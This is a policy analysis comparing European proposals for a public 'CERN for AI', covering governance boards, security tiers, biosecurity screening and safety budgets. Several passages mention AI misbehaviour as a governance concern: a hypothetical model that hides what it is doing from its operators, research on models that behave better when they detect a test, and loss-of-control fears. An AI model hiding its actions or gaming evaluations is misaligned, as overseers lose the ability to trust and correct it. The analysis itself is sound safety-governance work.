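Poor reproducibility gets more attention than any other risk. SAPEA describe several ways AI makes it harder for one laboratory to check another's results. Researchers leave out details of their code, data or computers, nobody can trace where a dataset came from, or the model's output comes without an explanation. If a company owns the model, the researchers cannot publish its workings. The advisers' remedies include transparent public models, shared standards for datasets, and watermarks that distinguish AI-generated data from measurements. They also want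 universities to reward people who validate and reproduce earlier work as well as those who train new models.

The advisers say less about misuse. They ask for tools to assess, monitor and report it, and name biological weapons, fraud, hacking, deepfakes and "aggressive military AI applications". They don't say who would build the tools or receive the reports.

### The argument over a distributed institute

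On the day of publication, Holger Hoos of CLAIRE told Science|Business that he was "thrilled" to see the idea gaining ground but found the plan too narrow. He said it was mostly about speeding up science, while AI for manufacturing, engineering and public administration mattered too. He also complained that the advisers had not asked him or much of the field for their views, although a policy adviser for SAPEA said the consortium had spoken to a member of CLAIRE's extended core team.

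Vestager defended the narrow focus, calling science "probably one of the best use cases" for AI. A Commission official added that Europe could lead in scientific tools instead of imitating American chatbots.

The advisers gave no cost estimate. Grobert said this was for the Commission to decide and that it needed a "bold approach". Mattias Björnmalm, secretary general of CESAER, an association of universities of science and technology, liked the focus on science but wanted a clearer budget. He pointed out that politicians often announce ambitions and then cut the programmes that would pay for them. A Commission source thought the most plausible route was a pilot within Horizon Europe that could grow from 2028, when the next research programme begins. RAISE, the Commission's later programme for AI in research, adopted part of the advice.

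Most of the argument was about whether the institute should be distributed. EDIRAS would link existing bodies and add new nodes as needs changed. Hoos wanted a new central facility with supercomputers used only for AI, and said that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point". He feared that governments could set up a distributed institute cheaply by renaming "rather ineffective existing initiatives".

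Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni (2024), in *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*, replied that they had found no consensus among scientists on the question, and gave three reasons for their choice:

- AI will help all disciplines only if researchers everywhere have fair access to the equipment.
- A central institute could draw the best people away from their universities and companies, and the EU would then need other policies to compensate.
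- A review panel had criticised the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, for a centralised governance structure that was "not representative of the whole community".

None of these concerns is decisive. Fair access depends on who may use the computers and for how long, wherever the computers are. CLAIRE had already tried to address the second concern by having scientists visit its hub for limited periods. In the Turing Institute's case, the panel wanted a more diverse board, but a board can be diverse or narrow whether an institute has one site or many.

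Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, argued that extending Europe's existing supercomputing network would be cheaper and better than starting from scratch. A Commission source doubted that member states would agree on a location for a single site, given how sensitive AI is.

The advisers and Hoos also had different institutes in mind. The advisers described a service for thousands of users in unrelated fields, who have no reason to gather in one place, so a distributed form suits it. Hoos wanted an organisation that would develop AI, where close collaboration matters more. His worry about renaming was still well founded, because the advisers allowed EDIRAS to "complement, coordinate or liaise with" existing bodies in any combination. Grobert promised heavy investment in new infrastructure, but the recommendations set no minimum for new spending that the Commission could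 be held to.

In July 2024, after von der Leyen had announced her priorities for a second term, Grobert again warned against "a single monolithic entity" (European Interest, 2024). Universities, which would receive more of the money under a distributed approach, later supported it as well. In *The role of universities in the European Union's ambitions for AI*, its response to a Commission consultation, the European University Association (2025) asked for a distributed approach with competitive calls for access.

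### The CEPS plan

Renda started from Europe's economic weakness. By his figures, private investment in AI in 2023 was €62.5 billion in the United States and at most €9 billion in the EU and Britain together. Researchers at the Council of the EU had estimated that American developers were building 73% of the most advanced language models and Chinese developers another 15%. Like CLAIRE and ELLIS, Renda worried about researchers leaving for America. Europe's AI investment was concentrated in a few cities, chiefly London, Munich, Paris and Eindhoven, whose companies hardly worked together. Renda concluded that Europe would remain "vulnerable to external pressure" if a few foreign companies continued to supply its digital infrastructure.

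He compared six proposals, judged them compatible, and took most of his plan from three of them. EDIRAS covered science, CLAIRE's moonshot covered robotics and industry, and the proposed fund for digital infrastructure covered public services. Together they would "secure the design, development, deployment and uptake" of advanced trustworthy AI in those three areas by 2035. The programme would extend from basic research through chips, data and computing to training the people who use the finished systems.

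This is much wider than a laboratory. Renda insisted on measurable objectives with deadlines, but "cutting-edge" and "uptake" are hard to measure, and he set no threshold for either. In 2019 he had concluded that AI had no "single, easily specified set of milestones" suitable for an EU research mission, and the 2024 paper does not supply any. He presented it as a scoping paper and conceded that the scope, justification, organisation and timetable of such an initiative were still unclear.

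He proposed that representatives of all the groups concerned oversee the programme, but that "highly entrepreneurial" individuals run it with wide discretion to take calculated risks. They would manage research as a portfolio, funding several approaches to the same problem because nobody knows in advance which will work. The programme could take the legal form of a Joint Undertaking, another EU research instrument or an entirely new body, but it would need enough financial independence to make and carry out its own decisions. Research and testing would take place at many sites under central management.

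Renda described CERN as distributed too, which seems odd for a laboratory built around one accelerator complex. Koski had made a similar comparison, noting that most CERN scientists are based elsewhere. Supporters of a centralised institute and supporters of a distributed one can therefore both cite CERN.

Renda put the cost at €100–120 billion over seven years, or about €14–17 billion a year, but gave no breakdown. The annual sum is close to that in CLAIRE's moonshot, though Renda's programme would have more to do. The money could come from the EU budget, member states and private foundations. Some research could begin in 2025, but most of the work would fall under the EU's next long-term budget, from 2028 to 2034.

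The paper is most useful on trustworthy AI, which Renda treated as an unsolved research problem, whereas CLAIRE had mainly promised it. He adopted the EU's seven requirements and noted that all the proposals he had compared "say very little" about the technology needed to meet them. He considered existing generative models inadequate, partly because they make things up. Developers would also need far more detailed guidance for each use, because the standards for adequate human oversight and for a sufficient explanation of a decision differ between a hospital and a factory.

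Renda hoped that European work on machine reasoning might solve part of the problem, since American researchers seemed to have lost interest in it. But American companies soon made reasoning a central feature of their models, mostly by training language models to work through problems in steps rather than by using the explicit logical methods that many Europeans preferred. Renda did not commit the programme to either method, and his portfolio could have included both.

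### Safety in the two designs

The advisers mostly take safety to mean reliable science, along with protection against misuse. They name biological weapons, which makes them more specific about catastrophic misuse than CLAIRE or ELLIS had been. Their recommendations don't include loss of control, although workshop participants had raised it, wondering whether AI might one day direct resources to itself and "ultimately threaten the existence of humanity".

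Renda used the EU's seven requirements and did not discuss catastrophic risk. His survey mentions Eliot Jones's proposal for a global CERN for AI that would promote or research safer AI, but only in a footnote, because the proposal was not about Europe.

The advisers' plan would divide responsibility for safety between the skills unit, which would write research standards, and the monitoring node, which would report on risks. That is more than CLAIRE or ELLIS offered, but neither the unit nor the node would have authority over the people using the computers. Renda did not assign responsibility for safety to anyone in particular. He wanted the programme linked to the AI Office's work promoting AI, such as advice on good practice and access to test environments, but he did not suggest that the Office's enforcement staff should examine the programme's models.

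Neither design reserves money or GPU-hours for safety research. The AI in Science Council could fund such work, but applicants would compete with those from every other discipline. In Renda's programme, funding for research on trustworthiness would depend on what the managers chose for their portfolio.

Neither plan gives anyone explicit power to stop a training run or a release because it is dangerous. The advisers' monitoring node could issue reports, recommendations and guidelines. Renda's managers could presumably end a project that was going badly, but they would also be under pressure to deliver results by 2035.

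### What a facility for outside users can check

Suppose a university biology group asks EDIRAS for computing time to train a model on virus proteins. The group wants to predict which mutations would let a virus escape existing antibodies, so that vaccine makers can prepare. The same predictions could help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous.

Before the run, the facility's staff can confirm who the applicants are and where they work, ask what the model is for, and send the proposal to a biosecurity expert. Because EDIRAS would hold datasets as well as provide computers, it could also limit access to the most sensitive data. But reviewers can learn little from an honest application about what other people may later do with the model.

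During the run, the operators can see how many chips the group is using and for how long, and they can cancel the job, as any computing centre can. But these measurements don't show what the model is learning, and a group that brings its own data may have good reasons, such as patients' privacy, for not letting technicians read it. To find out more, the facility would have to employ people who can test models and require the group to submit partly trained versions.

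The most important check would come before the model's weights leave the facility. EDIRAS could test the finished model and, if the results were worrying, keep the weights on its own cloud and let approved researchers use them there. Once the group has downloaded the weights, anyone with a copy could train the model further on data that EDIRAS had refused to supply, using machines that EDIRAS could not monitor. This would usually take much less computing power than the original run.

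Such a restriction would conflict with the advisers' wish for transparent models and reproducible results, because other laboratories may need the code, data and weights to repeat the work. SAPEA acknowledged the tension between openness and preventing misuse, so its proposed protection institute could recommend exceptions. The advisers did not adopt that suggestion. They also wanted guidance on AI to reduce scientists' paperwork, but serious screening would add to it.

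Other safeguards might not catch the problem. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for research. University ethics committees mainly check that study participants have given informed consent, and training a model on virus proteins may involve no participants. EDIRAS's conditions for using its computing time could therefore be one of the few checks on the model. A distributed institute would have to apply these conditions consistently, since a group turned away by one node could otherwise try another. Even then, the group could rent chips from a commercial provider.

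A laboratory that trains its own models has more control over them, because it chooses the data, can test at any stage and holds the weights until it decides to release them. Parts of Renda's programme would have worked that way, although its test sites for outside companies and researchers would have faced the same limits as EDIRAS. Biosecurity screening would be unnecessary for most EDIRAS users, such as historians and climate scientists. The advisers' list of misuses could have served as a first filter. Only projects in fields such as virus design or hacking would then have needed close review, and a named person could have had the authority to refuse them.

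## The Centre for Future Generations blueprint

Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) specified their institution's internal organisation down to the directors' posts and voting rules, whereas the science advisers and Renda left theirs mostly open. The CFG researchers wanted a laboratory that would train its own general-purpose models, and they published the design in two parts. In September 2024, Daan Juijn, Bálint Pataki, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel made the case for it in *CERN for AI: The EU's seat at the table*. The paper listed nine features the laboratory would need, including computing power on the scale of the leading companies, a single site for staff, and strong security. *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, with David Janků as a fifth author, covered governance and legal form.

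The sequel draws heavily on a 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, which recommended research agencies like ARPA. ARPA (now DARPA) belongs to the US defence department and funded the forerunner of the internet. It gives each programme director a hard problem, a budget and a deadline, and mostly leaves them alone. Petropoulos and colleagues asked how this model would have to change if the agency's products might be dangerous. After five months' work, they presented their answer as a starting point for debate. Their proposed institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

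### Four programme areas

Juijn and colleagues called trustworthy AI "an unsolved scientific problem". They thought the leading companies mostly copied one another, so if one company's approach to safety failed, the others' probably would too. They therefore argued that a public laboratory should run between three and ten programmes on approaches that companies neglect, and accept that some would fail. This is a good argument for having alternatives in case the companies' approaches fail, although companies may have neglected some of these alternatives because they work less well.

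Petropoulos and colleagues sorted the work into four areas, foundational, scaling, applied and hardware, and gave three example programmes for each.

Foundational programmes would study how general-purpose models work and how to make them reliable. One example is interpretability, which means finding out what a model is doing from its internal activity. Juijn and colleagues compared part of this field to neuroscience and described a demonstration in which Anthropic manipulated a pattern inside its model Claude to make Claude steer conversations towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Safety researchers would like to do the same with patterns related to honesty, and to find out whether the reasoning a model writes out before an answer actually produced it.

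Another foundational programme would design models with mathematical guarantees, such as provable limits on their outputs. Britain's ARPA-style agency, ARIA, has put £59 million into a programme of this kind, called Safeguarded AI. The remaining example would make models reason more robustly and invent fewer facts. This would make a model safer to use in a hospital, but also more capable at nearly everything else.

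Scaling programmes would take methods that had worked in small experiments and build them into large systems. The main example is a set of "trustworthy foundation models" for sectors where transparency and accountability matter most. These would test the safety methods, because a technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one. They would also be the most dangerous systems the institution built. The other two examples, models for materials science and a dataset of anonymised European health records, have little to do with AI safety.

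Applied programmes would solve practical problems, often with models from the scaling programmes. AI for cybersecurity would help protect people from misuse, though Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use the same advances. The other examples are laboratory robots and systems to manage a continent's renewable power grid. A grid management system would rely on safety research more than it would contribute to it, because a failure could cut off electricity in many countries.

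Hardware programmes would develop chips that use less energy, sensors with AI built in, and tamper-resistant features that help verify how people are using AI chips. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, rival governments could use such features to check each other's large training runs, much as nuclear inspectors check reactors. The features could also make it harder to assemble chips into very large clusters, or make a chip unusable after someone tampers with it.

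The Centre for Future Generations suggested placing this research in the laboratory's hardware track, but admitted that nobody had a complete solution. Owners might find ways around the controls, and cautious buyers might not want chips that report on them. Designing and manufacturing chips also takes years, and Europe has little expertise in AI chips. But if the research succeeded, it could help control models trained anywhere, whereas most of the other programmes would directly affect only the laboratory's own models.

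Three of the twelve examples are clearly AI safety research: interpretability, mathematical guarantees and hardware for oversight. The cybersecurity programme and the foundation models could also contribute to safety, depending on how the directors ran them.

### From a research idea to a released model

Suppose a researcher in Prague has a method for detecting when a model's stated reasons differ from what drives its answer. She responds to an open call, and the institution takes her on as a programme director on probation. For three months, a panel of independent experts helps her refine her plan, which must specify her strategy, the resources she needs, how she will measure success, and when outsiders will review the work. The panel then makes a recommendation to the institution's directors, who decide.

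After that she has much more freedom to hire people, award grants and choose partners. Petropoulos and colleagues took this arrangement, which puts most of the scrutiny at the start, from ARIA. It works well when the main risk is wasting money on a bad idea. It is less suitable for AI models, because a panel judging a plan cannot examine a model that nobody has trained yet.

The directors next assign the project to a security tier and to one of two tracks. The researcher's early experiments use small models that anyone can download, so they go in the lower tier and on the outside track, which is modelled on ARPA. She would fund and coordinate university groups and companies across Europe rather than run a large team of her own. "Systems engineers", technical staff who follow many programmes at once, would look for uses for her method and put her in touch with other teams. DARPA spent 7–9%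 of its research budget on such staff in 2017.

The in-house track is for work that needs secrecy or a team that stays together for a long time, including the training of large models. It is based on the focused research organisation, a full-time group with a single technical goal. If the Prague method worked on small models, an in-house team could build it into a large one. This would take many chips, and the board of member governments would have to approve any "significant" decision to scale up. Petropoulos and colleagues do not define "significant" by computing power or expected capability, so the directors might be able to start a fairly large training run without the board's approval.

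Each programme would last five to seven years. Juijn and colleagues had criticised the EU's AI Act because it would take seven years to go from first draft to full effect, which they called "unacceptably long" given the pace of AI. A seven-year safety programme would have the same problem unless its director used the reviews to change course.

When a model is ready, the institution could distribute it in three ways, depending on the danger:

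- Normally it would publish the weights, so that small companies and researchers could build on them.
- If publication was too risky, for example because the model could help with cyberattacks or synthetic biology, it would license the weights to selected companies in return for funding.
- If the model raised extreme security concerns, it would keep the weights and let customers use the model remotely.

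Licensing is the weakest of these safeguards because it sends the weights outside the facility, and they could be stolen from any licensee. Sastry and colleagues, who also suggested licensing, wanted the recipients to have very strong security. Petropoulos and colleagues require "qualified firms" but do not say what security a firm would need to qualify.

All three options involve some form of release, and none covers a model too dangerous to offer even remotely. The institution would also have financial reasons to release models, since licences would help pay for its programmes and remote services might earn more than the programmes cost. Juijn and colleagues had suggested dividing the benefits through a shareholder system, so the governments approving a release could profit from it.

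### The boards and their powers

Petropoulos and colleagues divide authority between a board of governments, two boards of independent experts, and a small group of directors.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member Representative Board | One political representative per country, subject to a supermajority vote, and possibly one from the European Commission to break ties | Quarterly reports from the directors and advice from both expert boards | Appoint and replace the Executive Director; approve significant scaling and release decisions; admit new members |
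| Mission Alignment Board | Independent experts; members propose their own successors, whom governments must approve | Results of its own audits on strategic questions | Advise on the first choice of programmes; publish parts of its audits; draft plans for changing the governance |
| Scaling and Deployment Board | Independent experts, whom governments appoint at staggered intervals | Results of its own audits of safety and security rules | Advise on scaling and release; help write the safety and security rules and see that staff follow them |
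| Leadership | The Executive Director and directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations | The institution's daily work | Make all internal decisions; the Executive Director can overrule and dismiss the other directors |

Petropoulos and colleagues chose a main board made up only of politicians, whereas CERN's council also includes scientists. They expected governments to seek influence over AI in any case and preferred them to do it openly. The board would decide only strategic matters, to keep countries from steering money towards their own industries. Companies could advise but not vote. Votes would depend partly on how much each country paid, unlike at CERN. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, whose threshold would be negotiated.

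The Commission's seat would create a conflict of interest, because the Commission would help govern a laboratory that its own AI Office had to regulate.

The main safety rules would be in a Safety and Security Framework, which would set the capability levels at which a model needs more protection. For example, a model that reached a certain level in synthetic biology would need extra monitoring. Petropoulos and colleagues wanted the framework to build on those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on the code of practice that experts were then drafting under the AI Act. The directors and the Scaling and Deployment Board would write the framework, and the governments would approve it.

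The Scaling and Deployment Board and the Director of Security would then share responsibility for making sure that staff followed the framework. The board would also carry out the "independent audits" of how well this was working, so it would be checking its own work. Giving the audits to the Mission Alignment Board would solve this fairly easily.

A separate Responsible Governance Plan would prepare for changes to the institution itself. It would list events that trigger stronger controls, such as a model with such extreme dual-use abilities that more staff need security clearance. This is one of the better ideas in the design, because people are unlikely to agree quickly on new rules during a crisis. But Petropoulos and colleagues are inconsistent about who approves the plan. One passage requires both the governments and the Executive Director to agree, while another gives the governments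 final approval. If the Executive Director had to agree, they could veto limits on their own power.

### Security tiers and a lost risk unit

The two security tiers come from the 2024 report, in which Juijn and colleagues used a five-level scale from the American think tank RAND. A system at the lowest level (SL1) can probably keep out amateurs with about $1,000 to spend. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders with about $1 million. SL5 might withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, who could spend $1 billion.

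The lower tier would have SL1 or SL2 protection and hold most of the institution's research, which partners could share. The upper tier would have SL3 or SL4 protection and hold sensitive defence work and any model that crossed a danger threshold. SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hackers, but not their most determined attacks. A model that had cost billions of euros would be an obvious target for such attacks, and Juijn and colleagues accepted that the upper tier might later need SL5.

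The blueprint gives interpretability research as an example of lower-tier work. That is fine for studies of public models, but researchers who want to examine a model's internal activity usually need its weights. The institution would keep its most dangerous weights in the upper tier, where outside collaborators could rarely go. It would therefore need a good number of safety researchers with upper-tier access, or its most dangerous models would be studied the least.

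The upper tier would also have contained a unit called RAID, for risk assessment, information sharing and disclosure. RAID would have evaluated the risks of frontier models, collected incident reports from companies, and alerted the relevant national authorities. It would have been independent of regulators so that companies had less reason to hide problems. Cybersecurity findings would have gone to the EU's cybersecurity agency, but RAID would have kept responsibility for risks specific to AI, "like deceptive or autonomous behaviour".

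That is the closest either report comes to putting someone in charge of preventing loss of control. The bodies that Petropoulos and colleagues describe in 2025 do not include RAID, and none of them has its job. The Commission's science advisers had similarly reduced SAPEA's proposed institute for monitoring dangers to a small node.

### Where it would be and who could join

Juijn and colleagues proposed putting researchers and chips at separate sites. In-house researchers would work at a single talent hub in a well-connected city that already had an AI community. The chips would be housed at one to five compute hubs with plenty of space and clean power. This combines Hoos's case for bringing people together with ELLIS's view that computers should go where energy is cheap and clean.

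The blueprint limited the number of compute hubs to five because, as ELLIS had also argued, developers cannot split a large training run across many distant sites. If the institution bought 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" and divided them among five hubs, each hub could still train models of the size that leading companies were developing in 2024. Juijn and colleagues argued for a talent hub because AI companies, governments and safety institutes were competing for few people. They also thought that researchers in one place could share what they learned more easily.

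Countries without a hub would have less reason to pay. The outside track helps because programme directors could fund research in many countries while the sensitive work stayed in one place, but it also makes the institution more complicated. In October 2025 Reddel complained that the Commission's strategy for AI in science was "trying to do too many things at once". The Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* lists his three options for Europe: helping academics get computing power, building an ARPA-style agency, or creating a frontier laboratory. The blueprint he had co-written combined the last two.

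The Centre also changed its position on members outside the EU. In 2024 it proposed starting with a European project and perhaps admitting others later. By 2025 it wanted the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, to bring in money and researchers and to show that the admission rules worked. Britain and Canada also had AI safety institutes, and Petropoulos and colleagues admired how quickly the British one had hired good people.

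Full members would have votes and access to the upper tier, while partial members would pay less and use only the lower tier. Each applicant would have an existing member as its "champion", and expansion could require a supermajority of all full members as well as a supermajority of the founders. The membership criteria might include democracy, human rights and the rule of law.

Members could also punish a country by suspending its voting rights, restricting its access to sensitive technology or, in serious cases, expelling it. One ground for expulsion is "deliberate obstruction of CERN for AI's mission". A government that kept voting against large training runs because it thought they were unsafe could face this accusation. It could reply that the mission is trustworthy AI, but an explicit exemption for safety objections would protect it better.

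### Why a Joint Undertaking

Petropoulos and colleagues set seven conditions for the legal form: freedom to hire at competitive salaries, funding from both public and private sources, commercial work, a way of sharing benefits, public control, full membership for countries outside the EU, and a quick start. CFG asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare six existing models: CERN, Euratom, the European Research Council, EuroHPC, the consortia that run shared European research facilities, and Imec, a Belgian research centre for chips.

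The Good Lobby preferred a Joint Undertaking like EuroHPC, provided the EU adapted it to the purpose. Such a body can take money from governments and companies, do commercial work and have a board made up entirely of public representatives. Countries outside the EU can also join, as some have joined EuroHPC. EuroHPC was running ten months after the Commission proposed it.

Petropoulos and colleagues rejected a treaty like CERN's because it would take too long. They rejected the European Research Council's form because the council is not a separate legal entity and cannot do joint research with companies. They gave no specific reasons against Euratom, the research consortia or Imec. The six models did not include a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, the form in which member states hold most of the votes.

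EuroHPC is a mixed precedent. Petropoulos and colleagues cite the EU's auditors, who found that it had recruited only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36. The 2024 cost estimate for the new laboratory was based on 3,000 staff. Petropoulos and colleagues blame part of the recruitment difficulty on restrictions that EuroHPC had imposed on itself, and think better founding rules would avoid it. They may be right, but EuroHPC also had trouble finding rare specialists, and an AI laboratory would need many more of them.

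Politics also accounts for part of the treaty's slowness. Seifert writes in *All sounds good except when you look*, a sympathetic response to the blueprint, that CERN took almost four and a half years to go from first public proposal to full ratification, and that more than two of those years passed before eleven countries signed even a preliminary agreement. A Joint Undertaking would avoid national ratification, but its supporters would still have to persuade governments to support the laboratory.

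CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE) reached the opposite conclusion in a December 2025 report. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* describes the centre CAIRNE wants as "treaty-based, publicly governed". A treaty would give the centre more independence, but CFG prioritised speed.

The choice of legal form also affects safety. EU legislation would set out the powers of a Joint Undertaking, and changing that legislation takes time. When EuroHPC needed new powers to support AI gigafactories, the EU had to repeat the procedure for founding it, as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) shows. A laboratory could hardly wait for that in an emergency, so the stronger controls in the Responsible Governance Plan would work only if the founding regulation already allowed them.

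### Is a quarter of the budget for safety?

CFG promises on its campaign page that the laboratory would make Europe "a global hub for AI safety and research excellence". In the reports, "safety" includes reliability, transparency, protection against theft and misuse, and methods for constraining very capable models. CFG's design is closer to AI safety research in the strict sense than those of CLAIRE, ELLIS, the science advisers or Renda, because it includes programmes on interpretability and provable limits.

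The blueprint has no director of safety. The Director of Security shares responsibility for the safety framework with the Scaling and Deployment Board, but works for an Executive Director who can dismiss them. Preventing model theft is also a different job from assessing whether a model is dangerous, and someone very good at the first may have no training in the second.

The 2024 cost estimate has lines for chips, connections between them, buildings, staff, energy and operations, but none for safety. Yet in the same report, Juijn and colleagues criticised OpenAI for not giving its "Superalignment" team the computing power it had publicly promised. OpenAI had set up the team to work on controlling much more capable systems, and later disbanded it.

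Unlike the earlier designs, the 2025 report proposes reserving at least 25% of spending on both computing power and staff for foundational programmes. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that resources might otherwise "drift toward quick wins". On the 2024 figures, the minimum would be about 50,000 of the 200,000 superchips and the equivalent of 750 staff.

The quarter is for all foundational research, however, and none of it is set aside for AI safety. Directors could spend much of it on improving AI reasoning, which AI companies already pay for because it makes their products more useful. A programme can also belong to more than one area, so the directors might count part of a large training run as foundational. Nobody has an explicit duty to check the figure, although the Mission Alignment Board could choose to audit it. With four areas, a quarter is only an equal share, even though Petropoulos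 and colleagues call foundational research at least as important as the other three.

Even so, the quota could produce a lot of safety research. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* puts the AI industry's spending on safety at about 2% of its research and development budget. If the laboratory spent only half its foundational quota on safety, safety's share would be about six times as high.

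That submission applied the blueprint to RAISE, the Commission's programme for AI in research. The Centre for Future Generations suggested that RAISE first spend a substantial amount on trustworthiness and move most of its work to applications "as the trustworthiness challenge is addressed". It proposed no test for whether the challenge had been addressed, and a director under pressure to show results would probably decide too early that it had been.

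### If governments want a dangerous run

Suppose a foreign company releases an impressive new model, and the member governments want their laboratory to train a larger one. Tests on the laboratory's current model show that it sometimes hides what it is doing from its operators. The Scaling and Deployment Board advises delaying the new run until researchers understand why.

It is unclear whether the governments could go ahead with a run that the board did not support. In one passage, Petropoulos and colleagues say the governments would approve scaling decisions "proposed by the Scaling and Deployment Board". If only the board could propose a run, it could block one by not proposing it. But they also call the board's recommendations "advisory" and say that "ultimate control" would remain with member countries, so it seems more likely that the governments could overrule the board.

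The experts would still have some influence. They could report that the run would break the Safety and Security Framework, and ministers might not want to be responsible for ignoring them. But the governments approve the framework and could presumably change it. They also appoint the experts, although terms are staggered so that governments could not replace the whole board at once. The blueprint provides for publishing findings only from the Mission Alignment Board, and only in part, so the public might never hear of the warning. Petropoulos and colleagues do want protection for whistleblowers, which could help if a staff member were willing to speak out.

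In 2024, Juijn and colleagues blamed "toothless non-profit boards" for failing to restrain the heads of AI companies. Their own design gives the governments real power over the Executive Director, whom they can replace, but the only check on the governments themselves is advice.

A minority of governments could be a stronger check, since major decisions need a weighted supermajority. If the threshold were two-thirds and votes were weighted by countries' contributions to CERN, Germany and the United Kingdom together could block the run. But if stopping a run that the board had already approved also counted as a major decision, governments with more than a third of the votes could keep it going. The single-country pause that Sastry and colleagues suggested would avoid this problem.

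Once the run had started, the Executive Director could end it at any time, but it is not clear that anyone else could. The governments would normally receive reports every three months, by which time a run might be well advanced or over. The Director of Security and the Scaling and Deployment Board would enforce the framework day to day, but Petropoulos and colleagues do not give either of them the power to halt a run.

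*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post that criticises the whole idea, argues that the main obstacle to AI safety is a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research would not fix. Whether or not this is a good criticism of public laboratories in general, it applies to these boards, whose experts might fully understand the danger and still be unable to make anyone act on it.

A fairly small change to the founding regulation would help. It could let the Scaling and Deployment Board pause any run above a set amount of computing power for, say, thirty days. The governments could end the pause early, but only by voting publicly and giving written reasons. Elected governments would keep the final decision, which Petropoulos and colleagues care about, but they could not quietly ignore a warning. If the founders left the rule out, the Responsible Governance Plan could propose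 it later, but then the governments would have to agree to limit their own power.

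## A facility for safety research alone, or one that also builds frontier models

The Centre for Future Generations wanted a single institution to train large general-purpose models and do safety research. A safety laboratory could instead study models that companies have built, which would avoid most of the cost and danger of frontier training but leave the laboratory dependent on those companies. Supporters of both kinds of facility cite safety as a reason. Two groups proposed versions in 2023, neither of them writing only for Europe.

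### LAION's petition

LAION is a German non-profit best known for LAION-5B, a dataset for training image generators such as Stable Diffusion. On 29 March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the largest models, LAION published *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). The petition called on the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to build a public supercomputing facility on the scale of CERN, with at least 100,000 of the best AI chips. Researchers in machine learning and supercomputing would run it, and elected institutions in the participating countries would oversee it.

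The immediate aim was to replicate models as powerful as GPT-4 openly and quickly, according to heise online's *Open-source AI*. In a set of slides, LAION put the cost at about $5 billion, at $50,000 per chip, and wanted the EU to provide the machine to companies and researchers as it provides roads. The petition attracted 3,627 signatures in three months, according to openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023). Its target was 10,000, according to Analytics India Magazine.

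Openness was LAION's main safety measure. Researchers who can use a model only through a company's interface see little beyond its answers. With the weights and training data, they could also examine what the model had learned and where it had learned it. Schuhmann and colleagues expected this access to help academics and enthusiasts find faults sooner.

The petition called for dangerous work to be done in special safety laboratories within the facility, with graded security levels like those of biological laboratories. Internationally known experts would study high-risk developments there and design countermeasures, under rules issued by democratic institutions. The laboratories would have their own publicly funded compute, though the petition does not specify how much. Neither CLAIRE nor ELLIS had offered this to safety researchers.

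The laboratories were to study developments that would predictably do serious harm "according to broad scientific consensus". That standard is hard to meet. Within three months of the petition, the ELLIS board publicly disagreed with leading researchers about whether extinction deserved attention at all. A laboratory that waited for consensus would have worked on well-understood dangers and might never have started studying loss of control. Schuhmann and colleagues also did not say who at the facility could stop a training run or refuse to publish a model.

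LAION's petition calls slowing down "understandable but untenable" in the version on LAION's site and "misguided" in the version that people signed. LAION argued that companies and states would carry on in secret, and that public researchers would lose the chance to check the results. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, told Sifted that legislating for a slowdown was "a lost battle because models will get more powerful anyway". Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) presents the petition as an alternative to the moratorium.

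### The AI Safety Project

Later in 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues) described four bodies that governments might create. It was written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, including Yoshua Bengio, who had backed the ELLIS letter. One body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would develop frontier systems or buy access to them, and share them among its members. Another, the AI Safety Project, would do technical safety research.

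The Safety Project would follow the pattern of CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor project in France. It would have a lot of computing power, a strong engineering staff, and access to companies' models under agreements with the developers. Ho and colleagues gave no figures for staff, chips or budget. The staff would test models for reliability and dangerous capabilities, look for training methods that reduce the dangers, and work on security, monitoring and the response to accidents. The project would publish its safety findings, while members could jointly own any commercially valuable by-products or license them cheaply.

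Ho and colleagues argued that safety research should receive public money because it is a public good. Any company can use a published method, so each has an incentive to let others pay for the research. They also hoped that the project's reputation and equipment would attract researchers who would not otherwise work on safety. They expected the American and British governments, leading companies and civil society groups to start the project and other countries to join later, because countries differ in how seriously they take the risks.

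Safety is the Safety Project's whole purpose, so its director is responsible for safety and nobody has to reserve a share of the budget for it. This makes responsibility and funding simpler than in any of the European designs. But the project cannot stop a model's training or release, because the companies own the models and an agreement to let researchers study a model does not give the researchers a say in either decision.

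### How a safety-only facility would work

Such a facility might study, for example, whether a company's newest model behaves better when it detects a test than in ordinary use. The staff would first have to agree with the company on what access to the model they would have. Ho and colleagues distinguish research that needs only remote use of a model from research that needs its weights, and the two pose different risks to the company.

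| Access | What researchers could do | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Remote use of the newest model | Give it tasks that look like tests and tasks that don't, compare its behaviour, and try to provoke failures | Someone trains an imitation on its answers |
| Weights of an older model | Look for internal activity that shows the model has recognised a test | A leak of a model that competitors may already have matched |
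| Weights of the newest model | Check whether the same signs appear in the most capable system | Theft of its most valuable asset, and the spread of a dangerous one |

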